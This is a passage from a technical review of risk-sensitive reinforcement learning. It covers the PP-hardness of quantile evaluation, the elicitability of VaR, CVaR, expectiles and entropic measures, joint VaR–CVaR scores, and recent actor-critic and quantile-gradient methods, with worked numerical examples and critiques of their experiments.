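The result assumes a simulator that can sample any state and action, a fixed limit on the number of possible next states, and a planner that can solve the constrained problem. Lu and Yi conclude that a problem can be computationally hard without needing more data.

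For nested objectives, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) determines which members of a family that includes CVaR allow any worst-case guarantee from a finite number of samples.

### Why exact evaluation is PP-hard

Computing a quantile exactly can be hard even if the agent knows every transition probability and has only one policy. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove this by turning a counting problem into an MDP. Given $n$ positive whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with sum $W$, the problem is to decide whether at least $M$ subsets have a total of at most $K$.

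The MDP has two states and one action. At each step, a fair coin flip determines the next state. One state gives a reward of $w_i/W$ at step $i$, and the other gives no reward. Each sequence of coin flips selects a subset of the $w_i$, and the return is that subset's total divided by $W$. The probability that the return is at most $K/W$ is the number of subsets with total at most $K$, divided by $2^n$. So the quantile at level $(M - \tfrac12)/2^n$ is at most $K/W$ exactly when there are at least $M$ such subsets.

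For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the eight subset totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14, and five of them are at most 8. The quantile at level 4.5/8 is 8/14, which confirms that at least five totals are at most 8. The quantile at level 5.5/8 is 9/14, so fewer than six are. The same construction with a very narrow buffer shows that the buffered quantile is equally hard to compute.

The complexity class PP (probabilistic polynomial time) contains questions about whether more than half of a set of candidates pass a quick test. The better-known class NP contains questions about whether at least one candidate passes. An algorithm is considered fast here if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input. A problem is PP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PP. It would also give one for every problem in NP, so hardly anyone expects a PP-hard problem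 to have a fast algorithm.

Haase and Kiefer (2015) proved in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* that the subset question is PP-hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) had already shown that it is PP-hard to decide whether the total cost in a Markov chain without cycles stays within a budget with a given probability. The hardness of quantiles is therefore unsurprising, but the new proof shows that it holds even in a simple MDP. Xia and Pan cite a 2007 proof that optimising VaR is NP-hard, but in this MDP the agent has nothing to optimise.

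### Why approximation is still practical

The hard cases need rewards with many digits and a quantile level precise to about one part in $2^n$. If the rewards are small whole numbers, a program can track the probability of each running total. With 50 rewards of at most 100, there are at most 5,001 totals, compared with about $10^{15}$ subsets.

If the rewards produce too many distinct totals, the program can round them. Rounding each of $H$ rewards by at most $\varepsilon/H$ changes every return, and therefore every quantile, by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of totals is then of order $H^2/\varepsilon$. The same method can find a nearly optimal policy if the state includes the running total. VaR-Q-learning keeps its table small by rounding the risk levels instead.

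*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern for an agent that wants the best result from $k$ attempts. Exact planning is hard, but an approximation takes time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

The regret theorem for UCB-BQRL assumes an exact planner, which stores every return distribution that some policy can achieve from each state. Even with two states, two actions and five decisions, there can be 2.1 billion of them, so Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues tested a simpler version that tried only six candidate models before each episode and kept one distribution per state and stage. On the selling problem, with prices scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the median as the objective, its total loss over 2,000 episodes averaged 1.15, compared with 9.13 for UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for the mean, and 114.43 for Q-learning. They report no comparison of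 quantiles for the cautious level of 10%.

These losses are measured against an approximate reference that appears to be too low. A seller who holds out for at least 23 gets it with probability 53%, so the best median is at least 23. The learned policy accepts 22 from the start and lower offers later, so its median is at most 22. Against a reference of 23, it would lose 1/24 per episode, or about 83 over 2,000 episodes. The policy probably falls short because the planner keeps only the distribution that looks best from each state, and so reapplies the quantile at every offer. The reference calculation makes a similar simplification when there are too many combinations to check.

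## Which other risk measures can be learned this way

An agent can find a risk measure by minimising a loss only if the measure is elicitable. One test rules out many candidates: if two distributions share a value of the measure, every mixture of them must have that value too. (To draw from a mixture, toss a possibly biased coin to choose one of the distributions, then draw from the chosen one.)

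Ziegel credits the test to Osband's 1985 thesis. To prove it, suppose that $S$ is strictly consistent for the measure and that $t$ is a correct value for both $P_0$ and $P_1$. Let $P$ be the mixture that uses $P_1$ with probability $\lambda$. For any other estimate $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[S(t,X)] = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[S(t,X)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[S(t,X)] \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[S(y,X)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[S(y,X)] = \mathbb{E}_P[S(y,X)].$$

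So $t$ minimises the expected score under the mixture, and strict consistency then makes it a correct value there.

If $y$ is an $\alpha$-quantile of two distributions, it is also an $\alpha$-quantile of any mixture of them, because averaging the inequalities $P(X<y) \le \alpha \le P(X \le y)$ preserves them. The variance lacks this property, because a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 both have variance 0, while their equal mixture has variance 1/4.

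CVaR cannot be learned this way either. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a sure payment of 1 has a CVaR of 1. So does a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 2 otherwise, because its worst half is equal parts 0 and 2. An equal mixture of the two pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. Its worst half has probability 0.125 at 0 and 0.375 at 1, so its CVaR is 0.75. But a loss that led a learner to 1 for both original distributions would also lead it to 1 for the mixture, so no loss gives CVaR in all three cases.

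Gneiting showed in 2010 that CVaR is not elicitable, and Ziegel extended the result to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure, at least on classes of distributions that include every distribution with two outcomes.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a suitable loss exists. The worst possible outcome passes, because any mixture of two distributions with the same worst outcome also has that worst outcome, but Ziegel proves that it is not elicitable. The upper quantile also passes, even on the classes where no strictly consistent score for it exists.

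### Reading CVaR from the value of the loss

The quantile loss already contains CVaR, but in its minimum value instead of its minimiser. Since $\ell_\alpha(\delta) = \alpha\delta + \max(-\delta, 0)$, the expected loss of an estimate $y$ is

$$L(y) = \alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \Big\{\, y - \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-X,0)\big] \Big\}\Big).$$

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, recall a result by Rockafellar and Uryasev that the largest value of the expression in braces is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$, and that it occurs at the quantile. Hence

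$$\min_y L(y) = \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\big).$$

In the three-point example (0, 4 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the worst quarter of the distribution has probability 0.2 at 0 and 0.05 at 4, so the 25% CVaR is 0.8. The mean is 6.2, and $0.25 \times (6.2 - 0.8) = 1.35$, which is the minimum loss in the earlier table.

A learner therefore needs only two numbers. It keeps an estimate $v$ of the quantile, which it updates with the sampling rule, and a running average $c$ of the expression in braces:

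$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,\Big(v - \tfrac1\alpha\max(v-x,0) - c\Big).$$

When several values of $v$ are valid quantiles, any of them gives the correct CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every number from 4 to 10 is a median of the three-point distribution, and each gives the correct CVaR of 2.4. If $v$ is not a quantile, $c$ settles too low. For example, with $v = 5$ at $\alpha = 0.25$, it settles at −0.2 instead of 0.8.

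This works for the return of a fixed policy, but not for the values in a VaR-Q-learning table, because those values may belong to different policies. In the earlier coin-flip problem, the best total is 4 at levels below 0.25 and 14 at levels from 0.25 up to 0.75. Averaging these totals over levels up to 0.5 gives 9, but no policy has a 50% CVaR above 7.

To find the best policy for CVaR, an agent can instead fix $y$ and minimise the mean of the shortfall $\max(y-G,0)$, where $G$ is the return. If the state includes the reward collected so far, this is an ordinary problem of optimising a mean. The agent then has to search for the best $y$. In the coin-flip problem the best $y$ is 14, and the resulting policy is the same as for the 30% quantile.

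### VaR and CVaR as a pair

Fissler and Ziegel showed in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that a quantity with no strictly consistent score of its own can be part of a vector that has one. VaR and CVaR, for example, are elicitable together. The counterexample above no longer applies because the mixture test restricts only distributions that share both numbers, and the sure payment has the pair (1, 1) while the lottery has (2, 1).

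With $v$ for the estimate of VaR, $c$ for the estimate of CVaR and $x$ for the outcome, the joint score for rewards has the form

$$S(v,c,x) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{x \le v\} - \alpha\big)\big(g(v)-g(x)\big) + \varphi'(c)\Big(c - v + \tfrac1\alpha\max(v-x,0)\Big) - \varphi(c),$$

up to a term that depends only on $x$. The function $\varphi$ must be strictly convex, and $g(v) + \varphi'(c)\,v/\alpha$ must increase strictly in $v$ for every $c$. The distributions must have finite means and unique $\alpha$-quantiles, and the expected scores must be finite.

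The simplest case is $g = 0$ with an increasing $\varphi$. The derivative of the expected score with respect to $v$ is then $\varphi'(c)\,(F(v)-\alpha)/\alpha$ wherever $F$ is continuous, so $v$ moves towards the quantile for any $c$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $\varphi''(c)$ times the gap between $c$ and the expression that defines CVaR. Gradient descent on the joint score therefore makes the same two updates as before, with step sizes that depend on $c$.

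A common choice is $\varphi(c) = -\log(C - c)$, where $C$ is larger than any possible reward. For the three-point example at $\alpha = 0.25$ with $C = 20$, the expected scores are:

| Estimate of VaR | Estimate of CVaR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.9549 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.9557 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.9570 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0070 |

The correct pair has the lowest expected score, but the margin is small. Estimating CVaR as 2 instead of 0.8 raises the score by about 0.002. With $C = 2{,}000$, the same mistake would raise it by about 0.0000002.

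Similarly, Fissler and Ziegel proved that a spectral measure that is a weighted average of finitely many CVaRs is elicitable together with the quantiles at the same levels. The variance is elicitable together with the mean. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* gives the same explanation for CVaR and the variance. CVaR comes from the minimum expected score for VaR, just as the variance is the minimum expected squared error for the mean. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) treats the simpler case in which each component is elicitable alone, so adding the separate scores gives a joint score.

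Joint elicitability has a drawback when comparing forecasts. The score evaluates VaR and CVaR together, so a forecaster with a better CVaR forecast can still rank lower because of a worse VaR forecast. This matters less for an agent that learns both numbers anyway.

### Expectiles, shortfall measures and the entropic measure

Several risk measures do have a loss of their own. Choose an increasing function $u$ and define the value of a random reward $X$ as the number $y$ that solves

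$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X - y)\big] = 0.$$

We can think of $u$ as a utility for surprises, positive when the outcome beats the estimate and negative when it falls short. The value is the estimate at which the expected utility is zero. It minimises an expected loss whose derivative is $u$. It also passes the mixture test, because if the expected utility at some estimate is zero under two distributions, it is zero under any mixture of them. If $u$ is concave, so that disappointments weigh more heavily, this is a utility-based shortfall risk measure.

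| Measure | $u(\delta)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta$ | $\delta^2/2$ |
| Expectile at level $\tau$ | $\tau\delta$ if $\delta \ge 0$, $(1-\tau)\delta$ if $\delta < 0$ | $\tau\delta^2/2$ or $(1-\tau)\delta^2/2$ |
| Entropic measure, $b > 0$ | $1 - e^{-b\delta}$ | $\delta + (e^{-b\delta}-1)/b$ |
| Quantile at level $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ if $\delta \ge 0$, $-(1-\alpha)$ if $\delta < 0$ | $\ell_\alpha(\delta)$ |

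The quantile fits the same pattern, except that its $u$ is a step function. A step function isn't concave, so the quantile is not a shortfall measure in the strict sense.

At the $\tau$-expectile $y$, the expected excess above $y$ is $(1-\tau)/\tau$ times the expected shortfall below it, so the ratio is 3 for $\tau = 0.25$. Setting $\tau = 0.5$ gives the mean, and lower levels give more cautious risk measures.

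Solving the equation for the entropic measure gives a formula:

$$y = -\frac1b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-bX}\big].$$

The entropic risk measure tends to the mean as $b$ goes to zero and to the worst possible outcome as $b$ goes to infinity, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes. The next table compares the measures on the three-point distribution and on two versions of it with one extreme outcome, using $\alpha = \tau = 0.25$ and $b = 0.1$.

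| Outcomes | Quantile | CVaR | Expectile | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| −1,000, 4, 10 | 4 | −799.2 | −424.1 | −983.9 |
| 0, 4, 1,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 251.8 | 9.1 |

CVaR responds to the disaster and ignores the windfall. The expectile responds to both, which may surprise a user who chose it for caution.

To turn any of these losses into Q-learning, Delage replaces the squared loss and keeps everything else. With $y$ for the usual Q-learning target, the update becomes

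$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,u\big(y - Q(s,a)\big).$$

With an expectile, this is ordinary Q-learning with one learning rate for outcomes better than estimated and another for worse ones. Suppose the seller with two decisions left estimates the value of refusing at 10, and let $\tau = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A last offer of 20 raises the estimate by 0.25, and a last offer of 3 then lowers it by 0.54. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimate converges to 8.65, so this seller would accept a current offer of 9 that a seller who maximises the mean would refuse.

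This algorithm maximises a nested measure, because the value at $s'$ is already adjusted for risk. It has no counterpart to the random levels that recover the static quantile. The convergence theorem that Delage gives for nested expectiles with infinite horizons also has a finite-horizon version. It holds at any level strictly between 0 and 1, and Delage credits it to Shen and colleagues (2014) and to Hau and colleagues. Delage, Marzban and Li also adapted deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for continuous actions in which one network estimates values and another chooses actions. They changed only the value network's update, which uses the derivative of the expectile loss.

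The entropic measure has an advantage over the other nonlinear measures in the table. It satisfies a form of the tower property:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_b(R + \gamma G') = \mathrm{Ent}_b\big(R + \gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}_{\gamma b}(G' \mid S')\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}_b$ is the entropic measure, $R$ is the first reward, which depends on the transition, and $G'$ is the return from the next state $S'$. Without discounting, the static and nested versions are therefore equal. With discounting, the static version needs a smaller parameter at each later step ($b$, then $\gamma b$, then $\gamma^2 b$), so the agent keeps separate values for each stage. An agent that uses the same $b$ throughout learns the nested version.

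However, its gradient can be enormous. With $b = 0.1$, an outcome 1,000 below the estimate gives $u \approx -2.7 \times 10^{43}$, and a single such update would make the table useless. Learning the mean of $e^{-bX}$ and then taking the logarithm avoids this update, but the mean still depends almost entirely on the worst outcomes.

### Coherence and the case against VaR

The literature on finance judges risk measures by whether they are coherent. For a measure $\rho$ of a random reward, with higher values better, coherence means that:

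- a reward that is always at least as high has at least as high a value;
- adding a sure amount $m$ to the reward adds $m$ to the value;
- multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number;
- the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values, $\rho(X+Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

The last condition means that combining two positions never creates extra risk. VaR violates it. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and gains 5 otherwise. The 5% quantile is 5 for each loan, so the condition requires the 5% quantile of the total to be at least 10. But the probability that at least one loan fails is 0.0784, so that quantile is −95.

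The entropic measure fails the condition on multiplication. In the three-point example with $b = 0.1$, doubling every outcome raises the value from 5.4 to 9.1, not 10.7. Changing the currency therefore changes the agent's attitude to risk unless the user also rescales $b$.

CVaR is coherent but not elicitable, and VaR is elicitable where quantiles are unique but is not coherent. Ziegel asked whether any measure that depends only on the distribution has both properties, and found that the only ones are expectiles with $\tau$ at most 0.5, including the mean. The argument starts with lotteries that have two outcomes. A coherent measure values such a lottery at a weighted average of the two outcomes. If the lower outcome has probability $p$, the mixture test forces its weight to be

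$$\frac{p}{p + K(1-p)}$$

for a single constant $K$ between 0 and 1. These are the weights of the expectile at level $\tau = K/(1+K)$. For CVaR, by contrast, the weight is $p/\alpha$ up to $p = \alpha$ and 1 from there on, and no choice of $K$ gives this shape.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* compares all three measures and still favors CVaR or a more general spectral measure over expectiles, because joint elicitability removes the main objection to CVaR. CVaR is also easier to explain, as "the average of the worst 5%", than an expectile, which is defined by a ratio of expected gains to expected shortfalls.

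VaR does not measure how large losses are beyond the quantile. Ziegel mentions a partial answer to this concern, which is that the median of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is the quantile at level $\alpha/2$. The 5% quantile therefore describes a typical outcome among the worst 10%, but it still does not reflect the severity of rarer disasters.

VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR, though with light tails the difference is small. In the earlier example with 1,000 normal samples, the standard error is about 0.078 for the 5% CVaR and 0.067 for the 5% quantile. With heavy tails the difference can be decisive. If the losses have infinite variance, the usual error formula for CVaR no longer applies, while the one for the quantile still does. VaR is therefore a reasonable choice when all failures are about equally bad. If the size of a failure matters, learning VaR and CVaR together seems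 worth the extra difficulty.

### An actor and a critic for nested CVaR

Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the joint score to train neural networks on nested CVaR. In their actor-critic algorithm, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the value of the actor's policy.

With a nested measure, the critic needs the CVaR of the next value from every state the agent visits. An earlier method estimated it by simulating many extra transitions from each state and averaging the worst results, which requires a simulator and a lot of computation. With the joint score, each observed transition provides one sample for the critic, much as in Q-learning.

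The work is in terms of costs, but translates to rewards as follows:

1. The critic has two networks. One outputs VaR and the other outputs a nonnegative gap, and subtracting the gap from VaR gives CVaR. CVaR can then never exceed VaR.
2. The target is the reward plus the CVaR estimate at the next state, taken from an older copy of the networks so that it doesn't shift with every update.
3. The critic minimises the joint score of its two outputs against this target.
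4. The actor makes an action less likely in proportion to how far its target fell below VaR. Actions whose targets were above VaR have no direct effect.

The actor can learn from only about a fraction $\alpha$ of transitions, so Coache and colleagues enlarge its batches by a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each update uses twenty times as many episodes.

Large enough networks can provably represent the nested values to any accuracy, but training isn't guaranteed to find them. Errors accumulate backwards in time, since each target includes the estimate for the following period. The bounds in the proof roughly triple with every step back, but only because they bound VaR and the gap separately. The error in CVaR grows by at most the new fitting error at each step.

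In a small trading problem with five decisions, the learned policy resembled the one from the nested-simulation method except at extreme prices, and training took about half as long. In a portfolio problem with three assets, a nearly risk-neutral agent put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, and more cautious agents moved towards the least volatile one. The method extends to any spectral risk measure built from finitely many CVaRs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) applies the same idea to a broader family of risk measures, including risk-seeking ones, and also accounts for uncertainty about the distribution.

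### How the choice of score affects training

Coache and colleagues left open whether the choice of joint score affects training. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) tests this on a larger problem. An agent has sold a one-year option, worth about 12 dollars, on a basket of four American bank stocks. It trades the stocks on each of 252 days to offset the risk, and pays 0.1% of the value of each trade. Its objective is the nested CVaR of the worst 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% or 1% of outcomes.

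Six functions were compared for the role of $\varphi$. Let $d = C - c$ be the distance from the bound $C$ to the CVaR estimate, so that a riskier state has a larger $d$. In the direction of CVaR, the logarithmic score has curvature $1/d^2$, and the score called rational has curvature $2/(1+d)^3$. At $d = 100$, these are about 0.0001 and 0.000002. Of the other four functions, two have no lower limit, like the logarithmic one, and two level off, like the rational one. In theory, all six lead to the same pair of numbers, but a network has to trade off errors between states, and a score that levels off gives little weight to errors in the riskiest ones.

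The critics' estimates support this explanation. For agents trained on the worst 5%, the critic with the logarithmic score underestimated the nested risk by about 8%, giving 137 dollars where nested simulation under the same policy gave 150. The critic with the rational score underestimated it by about 30%, giving 108 dollars where simulation gave 154.

The effect on the policies was less regular. The three scores without a lower limit gave better hedges at 5% and 2.5%, but those that level off did better at 7.5% and mostly did better at 1%. At 1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases was 10.97 dollars with the logarithmic score and 8.81 with the rational one. Zhang and Godin suggest that extreme samples are so rare at this level that a sensitive score responds too strongly to them. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and all the runs share one random seed.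 Runs with different seeds would show how much of the pattern is noise.

### Why shifting the values mattered

A nested CVaR grows with each period it covers, because each step adds an allowance for bad outcomes. At the start of the year, it is more than eight times the static CVaR. This moves the critic's estimate far from the bound, into a region where the joint score is almost flat. For the logarithmic score, a value ten times as far from the bound has a hundredth of the curvature.

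Zhang and Godin correct this by shifting the value estimates. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to VaR and CVaR, so it doesn't change the best actions. They divide the year into blocks of days and train the last block first. They then freeze its value estimates, shift them by a constant that moves the targets back to where the score is more curved, and train the block before it. Afterwards they undo the shifts to recover the original values.

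The algorithm found a good policy only when it combined these shifts with a separate network for each day. It tended to diverge with separate networks trained without shifts, whether all at once or backwards, and with a single network trained with shifts. The mechanism isn't entirely clear, because flatness alone would explain slow learning better than divergence. But the comparison shows that strict consistency, which concerns only where the minimum is, doesn't ensure that gradient descent reaches it.

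### Static and nested hedges

Zhang and Godin also trained an agent on the static CVaR of its final profit. The table shows results for agents trained on the worst 5%. The last three columns give the average dollar loss in the worst 5% of 10,000 simulated paths, so lower is better.

| Agent | Mean profit after one year | Loss, one-year option | Loss, six-month option | Loss, two-month option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
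| Static | 0.22 | 4.16 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| Nested, logarithmic score | −1.11 | 4.89 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Nested, rational score | −1.12 | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.66 |

On the one-year option, the static agent has both a higher mean and a smaller tail loss. It holds more stock than the nested agents, and the expected return on the extra stock buffers it against losses. The nested agents avoid this extra exposure because it adds risk each day. The order reverses when the agents hedge options with six or two months left.

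Zhang and Godin take this as support for time-consistent objectives. The test somewhat disadvantages the static agent, though. It trained on options that start with a full year to maturity, and a static policy is optimal only for the problem as seen from the start. The state also leaves out the cash account, so the agent can't observe its past gains and losses, which the best static policy may depend on. A fairer comparison would retrain a static agent for each maturity and let it observe its past gains.

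At the 1% level, the static agent was trained to minimize the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, but its average of 9.42 dollars was higher than that of several nested agents. No policy can beat the true static optimum on this measure, so the static agent's training must not have found that optimum.

### Quantile gradients for static CVaR

The usual way to train a network on static CVaR is to sample a batch of trajectories, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ and adjust the policy to make them less likely. With 20 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.1$, only the worst two are kept, so the agent learns nothing from its successes. A trajectory whose return equals the estimated quantile has no weight, so the gradient is zero if all the worst trajectories have the same return.

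Luo and Delage address this with the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels below $\alpha$. They maximise

$$\omega\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\big], \qquad \beta \text{ uniform on } [0,\alpha].$$

The two terms are equal, so the objective stays the same and only the way the agent estimates the gradient changes. For the quantile term, a critic learns quantiles of the return from every transition by minimising the quantile loss. The agent draws a starting level below $\alpha$ and updates it along the trajectory, as in VaR-Q-learning. It then reinforces actions whose targets exceed the critic's quantile at the current level. The policy depends only on the state, which avoids averaging quantiles that belong to different policies.

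The experiments cover three tasks, with 10 random seeds and 20 trajectories per update. In a maze with $\alpha = 0.1$, each step gives a reward of $-1$ and reaching the goal gives 10. The shortest path crosses a square that adds noise with a standard deviation of 30, and a longer path avoids it. In a lunar landing task with $\alpha = 0.2$, landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. In a pendulum-balancing task, also with $\alpha = 0.2$, moving past a certain point adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 at every step.

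In the maze, the usual CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy because its worst returns were often identical. The new method quickly learned to take the long, safe path. Return capping, another method, also reached high returns but did not always choose the safe path, even though it received the correct quantile in advance. In the landing task, only the new method landed on the safe side almost every time, and it had the highest 20% CVaR. It also combined high returns with safe behaviour on the pendulum.

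Two details of the setup suggest that the quantile term is more than an aid to the CVaR term. In the landing and pendulum tasks, $\omega$ starts at 0.5 and later falls to zero, which leaves only the quantile gradient. The critic also has only ten quantile levels, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.1$, rounding to this grid leaves essentially one level below $\alpha$, so the quantile term in the maze is the 5% quantile. This is the median of the worst 10% of outcomes, not their mean. The difference is small when the noise is Gaussian, but it could matter if the danger were a disaster with a probability below 5%.

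Luo and Delage adapted all three tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and left out others where an agent could score well by wandering near where it started. They prove that an idealised Bellman update for the quantile values is a contraction, but it is not yet known whether the version with a policy that depends only on the state converges from an arbitrary starting point.
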